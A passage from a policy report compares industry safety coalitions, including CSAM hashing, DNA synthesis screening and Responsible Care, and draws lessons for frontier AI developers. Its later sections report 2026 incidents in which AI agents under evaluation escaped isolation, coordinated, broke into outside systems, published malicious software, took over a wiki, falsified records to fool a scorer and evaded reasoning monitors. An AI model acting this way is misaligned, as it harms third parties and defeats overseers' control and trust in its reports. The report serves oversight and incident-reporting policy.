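2. Software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews it, and the company looks into the customer's institution and the intended use.
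4. The company fills the order or refuses it, reports it to the authorities if suspicions remain, and keeps a record. IGSC members keep theirs for at least eight years.

The second step resembles hash matching, since both compare something new with a shared list. What a match means is quite different:

| | Hash matching for CSAM | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | Fingerprints of images that people have judged illegal | Sequences linked to pathogens and toxins |
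| What the software looks for | Copies of a listed image | Similarity to a listed sequence |
| What a correct match shows | The material is illegal | The customer needs a good reason to have it |
| When the check happens | Usually at upload | Before the company ships the order |

A laboratory developing a vaccine may need a DNA sequence that would be alarming if someone else ordered it. In this respect DNA is closer to intimate images than to CSAM. The company therefore has to judge the customer as well as the sequence, and different people make that judgment differently. Jason Gammack, who runs the manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, wants objective standards that an auditor could check (Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

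Deciding which sequences belong on the list has also been difficult. IGSC began with pathogens that governments already regulated, much as GIFCT began with groups on a UN list, so companies did not have to decide what was dangerous. In 2023, US guidance added sequences from unregulated organisms if they contribute to disease or toxicity. The 2024 federal framework narrowed the list by leaving out sequences that belong to a regulated pathogen but are not known to contribute to harm. Both changes kept screening focused on the harm it was built to prevent.

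Companies repeatedly asked the government for an official database of dangerous sequences. Officials replied in 2010 that it was not yet technically feasible, and some later commenters warned that publishing one could be dangerous. SecureDNA, free screening software that began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This protects customers' trade secrets and keeps wrongdoers from using the list as a guide, but a secret list is hard for outsiders to audit, as are the lists used to detect child sexual abuse material.

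DNA synthesis companies find it harder to share warnings than platforms do, because a warning about a customer, unlike a hash, has to identify someone. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) argues for a "safe harbor" that would legally protect companies when they exchange such information.

Outside tests have found gaps in companies' screening, although IGSC called one test misleading because the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories. AI protein design has also made list-based screening less reliable, because a new design may not closely resemble anything on the lists.

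In 2025 researchers from Microsoft, IBBIS, DNA manufacturers and screening companies helped develop a software patch, after which the tools flagged 97 per cent of the test orders. Horvitz (2026) confirmed in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that upgraded tools performed better, but said other approaches were urgently needed. One option is to judge a sequence by what it would do instead of what it looks like. The US standards agency NIST is also developing benchmarks that measure what a screening tool can detect, so that a company could show its tool works before using it on real orders.

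### Who screens and who pays

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) had 23 members in 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, published that year by the American Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins, but nobody is required to test it again. Gammack, who works in the industry, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

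*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) puts IGSC members' share of the world market at more than half. But the 23 members would be only about one in nine of the roughly 200 manufacturers that IFP counts. Some non-members also screen orders, so the share of companies that screen is higher, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

The share of companies that screen seems to matter more than their share of the market, because someone looking for dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. That would make every supplier critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, but IFP disputes this. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let the police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. In IFP's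 model of a would-be attacker, screening brings little benefit until 50 to 60 per cent of companies do it, and a large benefit at about 80 per cent, which is IFP's target for 2030.

The comparison with car theft is a good argument for screening even if some suppliers don't take part. It is less reassuring about a pandemic, because a successful thief takes one car, while a single successful attack could kill millions. This kind of deterrence also requires that attackers not know which suppliers screen, but a government that tells researchers to buy from approved suppliers has to name them.

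Cost is the main reason voluntary screening has not spread further. Comparing sequences is cheap, and free tools exist, but checking customers is expensive because someone has to look up their publications, employers and legal status. IFP cites a study in which these checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A company with 10,000 new customers a year would spend about $140,000 on human review, or $12,000 with help from AI.

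AI reduces only part of the burden of screening. Companies that screen must also delay some orders and refuse others, and Gammack notes that a rival that doesn't screen may win the business. The price of DNA keeps falling, so the checks take up a growing share of what a company earns on each sale. The company that screens bears the whole burden, though most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy DNA. This puts careful manufacturers at a disadvantage as long as their competitors can choose not to screen.

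The economic case for screening is stronger for society as a whole. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that compulsory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. However, the benefit depends on the likelihood of a pandemic made with synthetic DNA, and there are no past cases to estimate that from.

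This helps to explain why manufacturers now ask governments to regulate them. In June 2026 several manufacturers signed an open letter calling on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, lists Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the other signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI sceptics and safety organisations also supported it, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The letter was easy for the AI executives to sign because the rules would bind another industry and would not regulate their own models' safeguards against biological misuse.

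The manufacturers, too, have a stake in the rules they support. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that rules could entrench large companies, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily. Free tools and public standards would reduce that risk, as would a market in which small manufacturers could buy screening from specialists.

### What became of the American framework

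DNA companies have long had some legal duties. According to Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025), more than 50 countries have export controls that make screening necessary. These controls are the main means of enforcement in most places, but they penalise a company only for sending dangerous material abroad without a licence.

The US government took up its advisers' 2006 suggestion under President Biden, whose October 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening requirement tied to research funding. Under the resulting 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that attested to screening their orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) gives the planned dates as 26 April 2025 for the first stage and October 2026 for a stricter second stage.

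President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May he signed another, meant to strengthen screening, directing officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to add means of enforcement. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, the order left the country without a working requirement, and Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were unsure which guidance still applied.

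The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screening tools, and test both tools and suppliers. The 2024 framework had relied on suppliers' own assurances. The tools will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, giving the government part of the role Church had imagined for a clearing house. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified tool has authorised. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

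*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time, and the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

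The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has no new reason to, so those that do screen remain at a cost disadvantage in that part of the market. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. NTI wants legislators to combine them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

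British and European rules stood as follows in late 2026:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Funding policy of November 2026 | Guidance of October 2024 | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 |
| Who has to screen | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
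| Penalty | Loss of federal funding | None | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue |
| Status | In force in stages until October 2027 | Published | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |

The British government named compulsory screening as a priority in 2025, but Mehta and Hopkins still described its policy as voluntary guidance in October 2026. The EU proposal is the most ambitious of the three because it would apply regardless of who pays for the research, and member states would have to audit suppliers.

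China has the most manufacturers of synthetic DNA but no national screening policy, though two of its major manufacturers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to IGSC. Foreign rules may influence the others through trade. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide, and suppliers in any country must meet American standards if they want those buyers' grant money. IFP's strategists spoke to a German manufacturer that had adopted a premium screening tool because customers had asked for a supplier that would keep them eligible for US grants.

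## What the six cases share and where they differ

No single factor can explain all six cases. DNA screening spread without any victim, and the parents' campaign over chatbots changed companies' practice without a shared tool.

| Case | Who pushed | Identifiable victims? | Already illegal? | Can a machine recognise it? | Shared tool | Who checks compliance | What law followed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
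| Child abuse images | US officials, NCMEC, Farid, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Known copies well, new images less well | PhotoDNA and hash lists | Nobody in the US | EU exemption for voluntary scanning; no US duty to search | Apple, for iCloud photographs; encrypted messaging services |
| Terrorist content | Governments | Yes, but they seldom led | Depends on the country | Known copies, but not their context | GIFCT's hash database | GIFCT vets new members; no outsider audits the list | EU one-hour removal rule | TikTok until 2025; X since 2025 |
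| Intimate images | Survivors, lawyers, a British helpline | Yes, and they submit the hashes | In some places | Known copies, but not consent | StopNCII | The FTC for removals, Ofcom for matching | TAKE IT DOWN Act; UK Crime and Policing Act | Telegram; Google for several years |
| AI-generated abuse images | Thorn, All Tech Is Human | Sometimes | Largely | With errors | None, only common principles | Companies report on themselves | Coverage in the EU's code of practice for AI developers | xAI, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs |
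| Chatbots and suicide | Bereaved parents, Common Sense Media | Yes, by name | No specific law | Poorly | None | Courts; independent auditors by 2029 | SB 243 and Adam's Law in California | No scheme to join; small companies escape audits until 2032 |
| Synthetic DNA | Manufacturers, scientists, policy researchers | No | Misuse is, most orders are not | Similar sequences, but not the buyer's purpose | A common protocol and free software | IGSC on joining; NIST under the new US policy | US funding policy; EU Biotech Act proposed | Most manufacturers by number, though some screen anyway |

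In all six cases, a practice spread at least to some extent. They can therefore show that a factor is unnecessary for a practice to spread, but they are much weaker evidence that any factor is enough.

### Five explanations

Sympathetic victims mattered most in the chatbot case. The parents had no tool to offer and no specific law to invoke, yet California enacted its first chatbot law within a year of Megan Garcia's lawsuit. The DNA screening case counts against this explanation, because the largest manufacturers agreed to screen even though nobody had suffered an attack. Victims may do more to produce laws than to change companies' practices. US government advisers recommended compulsory DNA screening in 2006, but even federally funded buyers didn't face a verified requirement for almost 20 years. However, Congress has also been slow to act on chatbots, which weakens the contrast.

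Blameless victims don't guarantee a campaign either. Carpenter (2007), in *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks*, asked humanitarian workers about the stigma against children born of wartime rape. The children were clearly innocent, but advocates had paid the issue little attention.

Agreement about what was illegal helped most with CSAM, because no company had to defend removing it. But GIFCT's founders built a database without such agreement, as governments had no common definition of terrorism. GIFCT, NCMEC and the DNA manufacturers all began with narrow lists that were hard to dispute, so a coalition can probably do without an agreed definition if it starts that way. Illegality can also be an obstacle, because AI developers cannot lawfully test whether their models produce CSAM.

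The best evidence that a cheap shared tool matters comes from comparing the early and later years of the CSAM case. Between 2003 and 2008 the victims were just as sympathetic and the material just as illegal as they were later, but the companies agreed on nothing. After Microsoft gave PhotoDNA away, Facebook and Twitter both adopted it within two years. The chatbot case weakens this argument, because OpenAI and Character.AI added safeguards without a shared tool. But they chose different safeguards, so a campaign without a common tool seems less likely to produce a common practice.

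A trusted clearing house seems to have mattered most for intimate images. The charity-run StopNCII has grown quickly, though some of that growth must be due to hashing images on people's own devices. DNA screening is a counterexample, since manufacturers never set up the clearing house that George Church proposed in 2004. The difference may be that platforms need other people's lists to match pictures, while DNA manufacturers can check their own customers.

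The GIFCT case best supports the threat of law as an explanation, because European officials were pressing the companies to act a year before the companies announced their database. The PhotoDNA case counts against it, because Facebook adopted the tool even though US lawmakers had good reason not to order such searches.

Companies that adopted a practice without facing the threat of law would help separate the effect of that threat from the effect of imitation. Runway, a video-generation company that follows Thorn's principles without having signed them, comes closest. But it published its policy four months after regulators on two continents began investigating X over Grok, so it may have been thinking about regulators as well as its peers.

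### A campaign that failed

People study coalitions that achieved something, and those that fail tend to dissolve without publishing a report. A collection of known cases therefore makes success look more likely than it is, and it can make a factor look decisive when the failures had it too. The six cases include two failures, the Technology Coalition's first five years and the DNA manufacturers' consortium of 2006, but only because something better followed them.

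Do Not Track is a well-documented failure. It was a signal that a web browser could send with each page request, asking the site not to track the user. According to Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, researchers built a prototype in 2009, which took one of them only a few minutes. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari had added it by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

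But browser makers could only send the request. They depended on websites and advertisers to honour it, and many of those made money from tracking. Websites and advertisers could also dispute what the request required. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) explains that the signal left unclear whether a site had to stop collecting all data or could still analyse its own traffic.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group on the Do Not Track browser signal in September 2011. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, eventually left because he saw no viable path to consensus. AdExchanger's *Ad industry consortium quits Do Not Track group* reports that the advertising industry's alliance then walked out, calling the group "a forum that has failed". Microsoft had meanwhile switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer,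 which undercut the idea that it expressed a user's deliberate choice. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", according to its notice (Jia, 2019).

Do Not Track had a tool that cost almost nothing and a neutral body to maintain it, but it lacked recognisable victims, agreement that tracking was illegal, and a law with penalties. This suggests that a cheap tool and a trusted institution are not enough by themselves.

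A sixth possible explanation is how much a safeguard costs a company's main business. Few platforms lose much revenue by removing CSAM, but honouring Do Not Track would have reduced what advertisers could sell. DNA manufacturers that screen orders fall in between, because they lose some business to rivals that do not.

### How the predictions from 1998 hold up

Keck and Sikkink expected campaigns to do best when they concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short causal chain. Child abuse images fit, and so do intimate images if losing control over pictures of one's body counts as bodily harm. The chatbot case fits only in part, because the victims were children but OpenAI disputes the causal chain. Legislators acted before any court had resolved that dispute.

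Terrorist videos fit Keck and Sikkink's prediction less well, because the chain from watching a video to committing an attack is long and uncertain. Manufacturers adopted DNA screening although the harm it guards against has had no victims, which seems to contradict the prediction. But Keck and Sikkink were writing about campaigns, and the manufacturers acted largely to protect themselves. The campaign for DNA security is still tiny, about as one would expect for a harm that has not happened. The prediction therefore holds fairly well for how much public support a harm attracts, but poorly for whether companies adopt a safeguard.

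Even as an account of campaigns, it leaves out how organisations choose their causes. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, found that at least as many equivalent weapons had drawn no campaign as campaigners had succeeded in banning. Land mines and blinding lasers had attracted campaigns, while depleted uranium and autonomous weapons had not received serious consideration at the time. She attributes much of the difference to decisions inside the best-connected organisations, which other groups look to when choosing issues. If Common Sense Media had concentrated on another issue, the parents' lawsuits might have remained private disputes for longer.

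Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms begin fits these cases well. Farid, Mary Anne Franks and Megan Garcia are all recognisable norm entrepreneurs, and most of them worked through an organisation with a wider membership. The account of how norms spread fits less well. It predicts a cascade, in which the remaining states quickly adopt a norm after a third have done so, but nothing similar happened among these companies. GIFCT grew steadily from 11 companies at the end of 2017 to 44 members in November 2026. IGSC had 23 members in 2022, 13 years after its founding, in an industry of about 200 manufacturers. Google adopted PhotoDNA five years after Facebook.

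The idea of a critical adopter is more useful. Facebook was one for CSAM, but no single company could be one for synthetic DNA or AI-generated images.

The reasons companies give for not following a practice are also a good guide to whether a norm exists. Google and Pinterest both gave reasons for not using StopNCII, which suggests that they felt they owed an explanation. Reddit and Twitter had once honoured Do Not Track, but when they stopped, they denied that a norm existed, and by then they were right. Reddit's privacy policy stated that there was "no accepted standard", and Twitter's explanation was similar.

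### Responsible Care and the difference between joining and improving

A company can adopt a practice without reducing the harm that prompted it. The best evidence on this comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that all its members had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

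King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could do this because US law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The method had four steps:

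1. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
2. They estimated what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year.
3. They took the difference between the actual and expected figures as the facility's relative performance, and averaged it across each firm.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved from year to year.

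Members started out dirtier than their branches of the industry and improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid careless firms, since outsiders could no longer easily tell them from careful ones. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement, because it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms. The safer conclusion is that they found no sign of a benefit from membership.

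Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later pointed out that this second result depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Their own study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), addressed the problem that firms choose whether to join. A company might join because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey, for example, but that pressure should have no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana. They could therefore use a firm's other plants to predict membership, and then estimate how membership affected pollution at the plant in question. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress.

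The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69.3 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large.

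This is the most important qualification to King and Lenox, because it means a programme without penalties can work for one harm and fail for another. A likely reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company and impossible to hide, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. By the same reasoning, a voluntary commitment should work better against failures that embarrass a company immediately, such as a chatbot posting sexual images in public, than against failures only the company can see.

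King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from informed outsiders. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could share its findings with a government regulator. In one case the regulator then inspected a plant and ordered it to shut down. King later said in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

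Checks alone may not be enough to reduce accidents. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Certifiers may also have checked that a company had the right procedures without checking whether they worked.

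Most of the six practices resemble Responsible Care before 2005. For example, IGSC does not retest its members, and the AI companies that signed Thorn's principles report on themselves. This weak oversight does not prove that the worst performers join to hide their records. Civitai signed with serious known gaps but let Thorn publish them, and xAI did not sign.

### Why reductions in harm are hard to show

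Judging what a safeguard achieved requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, because a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half between 1987 and 1996, but companies outside Responsible Care improved at least as fast as its members, so the fall cannot simply be credited to the program. Similarly, the steep rise in CSAM reports as PhotoDNA spread does not show that PhotoDNA failed.

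King and Lenox had public figures on the harm itself from both members and non-members, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Online platforms publish how much material they remove, but not how many people see known abuse images or execution videos before removal. It also becomes harder to show that a norm worked as more firms adopt it, because fewer non-members remain for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in an earlier draft of their pollution study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify.

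It is hard to isolate the effect of a code by comparing industries that have one with industries that don't, because the two groups differed before any code was adopted. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes at US trade associations, found that they emerged in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

Each of the six harms adds its own difficulty. Nobody is known to have attacked anyone with synthetic DNA before or after 2009, so the number of known attacks could not have fallen. Teenage suicide has many causes, and a company usually introduces a safeguard for all its young users at about the same time. Adam's Law could in principle allow a comparison between California and states without such a law, but companies may find it simpler to give every American teenager the same protections. That would benefit teenagers but make the comparison less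 useful.

Researchers can learn more by measuring whether a safeguard does its immediate job, which few of the coalitions have yet established. They can place test orders with DNA manufacturers that screen and with some that do not, and count how many go through. They can also compare how a chatbot responds in long, realistic conversations before and after an update.

A study of only the companies that adopted a safeguard could overstate the reduction in harm, because people move to other services, as ISIS supporters did. Researchers also have to follow what happens at the companies that did not adopt it.

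## Which of these practices frontier AI developers can copy

The coalitions in the six cases relied on five practices: a shared list of known dangers, a common tool, a clearing house, an emergency procedure, and public commitments with progress reports. By late 2026, developers of the most capable AI systems had at least a partial version of each. Some of this work goes through the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

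| Practice | Earlier example | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list | Hashes of known CSAM | Forum members' exchange of threats and weaknesses | People can reword an attack so that it no longer resembles the listed one |
| Common tool | PhotoDNA | Filters and monitors that each company builds for itself | The software has to judge meaning |
| Clearing house | NCMEC | Government offices that receive incident reports | None serves the whole industry |
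| Incident procedure | GIFCT's alerts | Each company's own response | The company that has to respond may have caused the incident |
| Commitments and progress reports | Thorn's principles | The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks | Keeping the promise could mean stopping work on a model |

A series of break-ins in 2026 shows how well these counterparts worked.

### The break-ins of 2026

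In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that can act on their own, such as by running programs or using websites. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

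OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

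The dates below come from Anthropic's reports and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent reach the internet without permission | The team, but not the leaders who handled a related security problem in July |
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No one at OpenAI |
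| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI makes the connection, tells Hugging Face and publishes a statement | Everyone |
| 24–27 July | Anthropic finds its three incidents and contacts the organisations affected | Two of the three, neither of which had noticed; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account | Everyone |
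| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | Everyone |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident, from January | Everyone |

Both companies published quickly, and both first accounts needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its models had broken in to obtain the answers to the test. METR concluded that the models had done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (training a model to behave as intended). It withdrew this in September because its models had discounted considerable evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Companies' first reports are useful as warnings, but someone else needs to check their explanations.

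### Shared lists

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, including "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats from people who try to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting without human control. Members may use the information only for safety and security. As with the first PhotoDNA and GIFCT lists, the narrow scope makes it easier for competitors to take part.

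According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their safeguards, but the Forum gives no figures. It has a better reason for secrecy than GIFCT, whose hashes are useless to terrorists, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can use a working jailbreak. It could still safely publish how many weaknesses members reported and how long they took to fix them.

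A shared list is less useful against jailbreaks than against banned photographs. A perceptual hash can recognise a copied photograph because the copy has to look like the original for anyone to want it. But people can reword a jailbreak as often as they like, as long as it still works, and it may fail on another company's model. A company that receives a jailbreak from another developer therefore has to work out what weakness it exploits and fix that, which takes more skill than checking uploads against a list.

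The traces an attack leaves behind are more like hashes, because services can search for them. After Anthropic's model published the malicious package, the company gave the public software registry that had hosted it identifying details to search for. A shared list of such details could help small services that have no contacts at an AI company.

### Common tools and biological misuse

AI companies guard against misuse mainly with filters that check what users ask and what the model replies. They also run monitors that read a model's written reasoning while it works and can raise an alarm. Each company largely builds its own filters and monitors.

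A shared tool looks most feasible for biological misuse. The Forum has used its agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" questions, which a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might both ask. A company could go further and give its filter away, as Microsoft did with PhotoDNA. But PhotoDNA only has to recognise a copy, while a biological filter has to detect dangerous answers, and whether an answer is dangerous can depend on who is asking. DNA manufacturers have the same problem when an order matches a listed sequence, but they can look into the customer's institution, while an AI company may know little more than a user's email address. Filters also do little for open models, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them.

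A lack of tools was not the main problem in the break-ins. OpenAI found in later tests that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise surrounding systems when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. However, its monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation.

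These estimates probably overstate how well the tools work, since both companies already knew what they were looking for. Still, the companies had useful safeguards that they did not apply to these tests. In the CSAM case, companies lacked a common safeguard until someone built PhotoDNA, whereas here there was no expectation that developers would monitor a model as closely during tests as after release.

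That expectation may now be forming. OpenAI requires its monitors for all tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that it has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt:

1. Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
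2. Check that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.
3. Tell the model which systems and actions are out of bounds.
4. Monitor the model continuously, and stop it if it goes outside those bounds.

Other developers could easily copy this list because they wouldn't have to share secrets with rivals or agree with them on a definition of danger. A developer can also write the list into its contracts with the firms that test its models.

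### Clearing houses and the duty to report

No organisation collects incident reports from the whole AI industry the way NCMEC does for CSAM. The Frontier Model Forum covers its six members, while California and the EU each have a government office that receives reports.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI Act, with fines for these developers since August 2026 |
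| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither law clearly covered what happened at Hugging Face. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the break-in fell below the threshold. The deception category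 makes this debatable, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. But they did so on a small scale and were trying to fool an automated scorer.

OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in. It is unclear whether it had to, because the EU duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies another gap. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to one another. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything.

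California's law partly addresses the problem of detection by letting members of the public file reports too, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. From 2027 the state must also produce an annual anonymized summary of incidents, which could show whether the same failure keeps recurring but not which companies are improving.

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out a voluntary process and describes six more cases from the previous six months. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force responded that developers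 must disclose incidents immediately. The task force also put a defence official in charge of designing a process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents the next day.

Older laws can apply to incidents that the reporting rules miss. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent break-ins but also to reveal less about them.

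The Forum worries about this effect and recommends keeping the exchange of safety information separate from formal reporting, because companies that fear penalties will share less. This separation is sensible for near misses and newly discovered weaknesses. But King and Lenox attribute the effectiveness of the nuclear industry's institute to its ability to take its findings to a regulator, and the Forum would lose that ability if the separation also covered actual break-ins. A reasonable compromise would protect companies that report a weakness before it does damage, and require companies to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's systems, whether or not they have released the model.

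### What an incident procedure would have added

When an attacker's video spreads, GIFCT alerts its members and the relevant governments, members search their own platforms, and everyone takes part in a debriefing. A similar body for AI developers could have helped in several ways in July 2026.

It could have asked every major developer on 16 July whether the agents in Hugging Face's systems were theirs. OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an alarm on its network. By then, its agents had gained control of one of its research clusters. Asking earlier might have prevented that.

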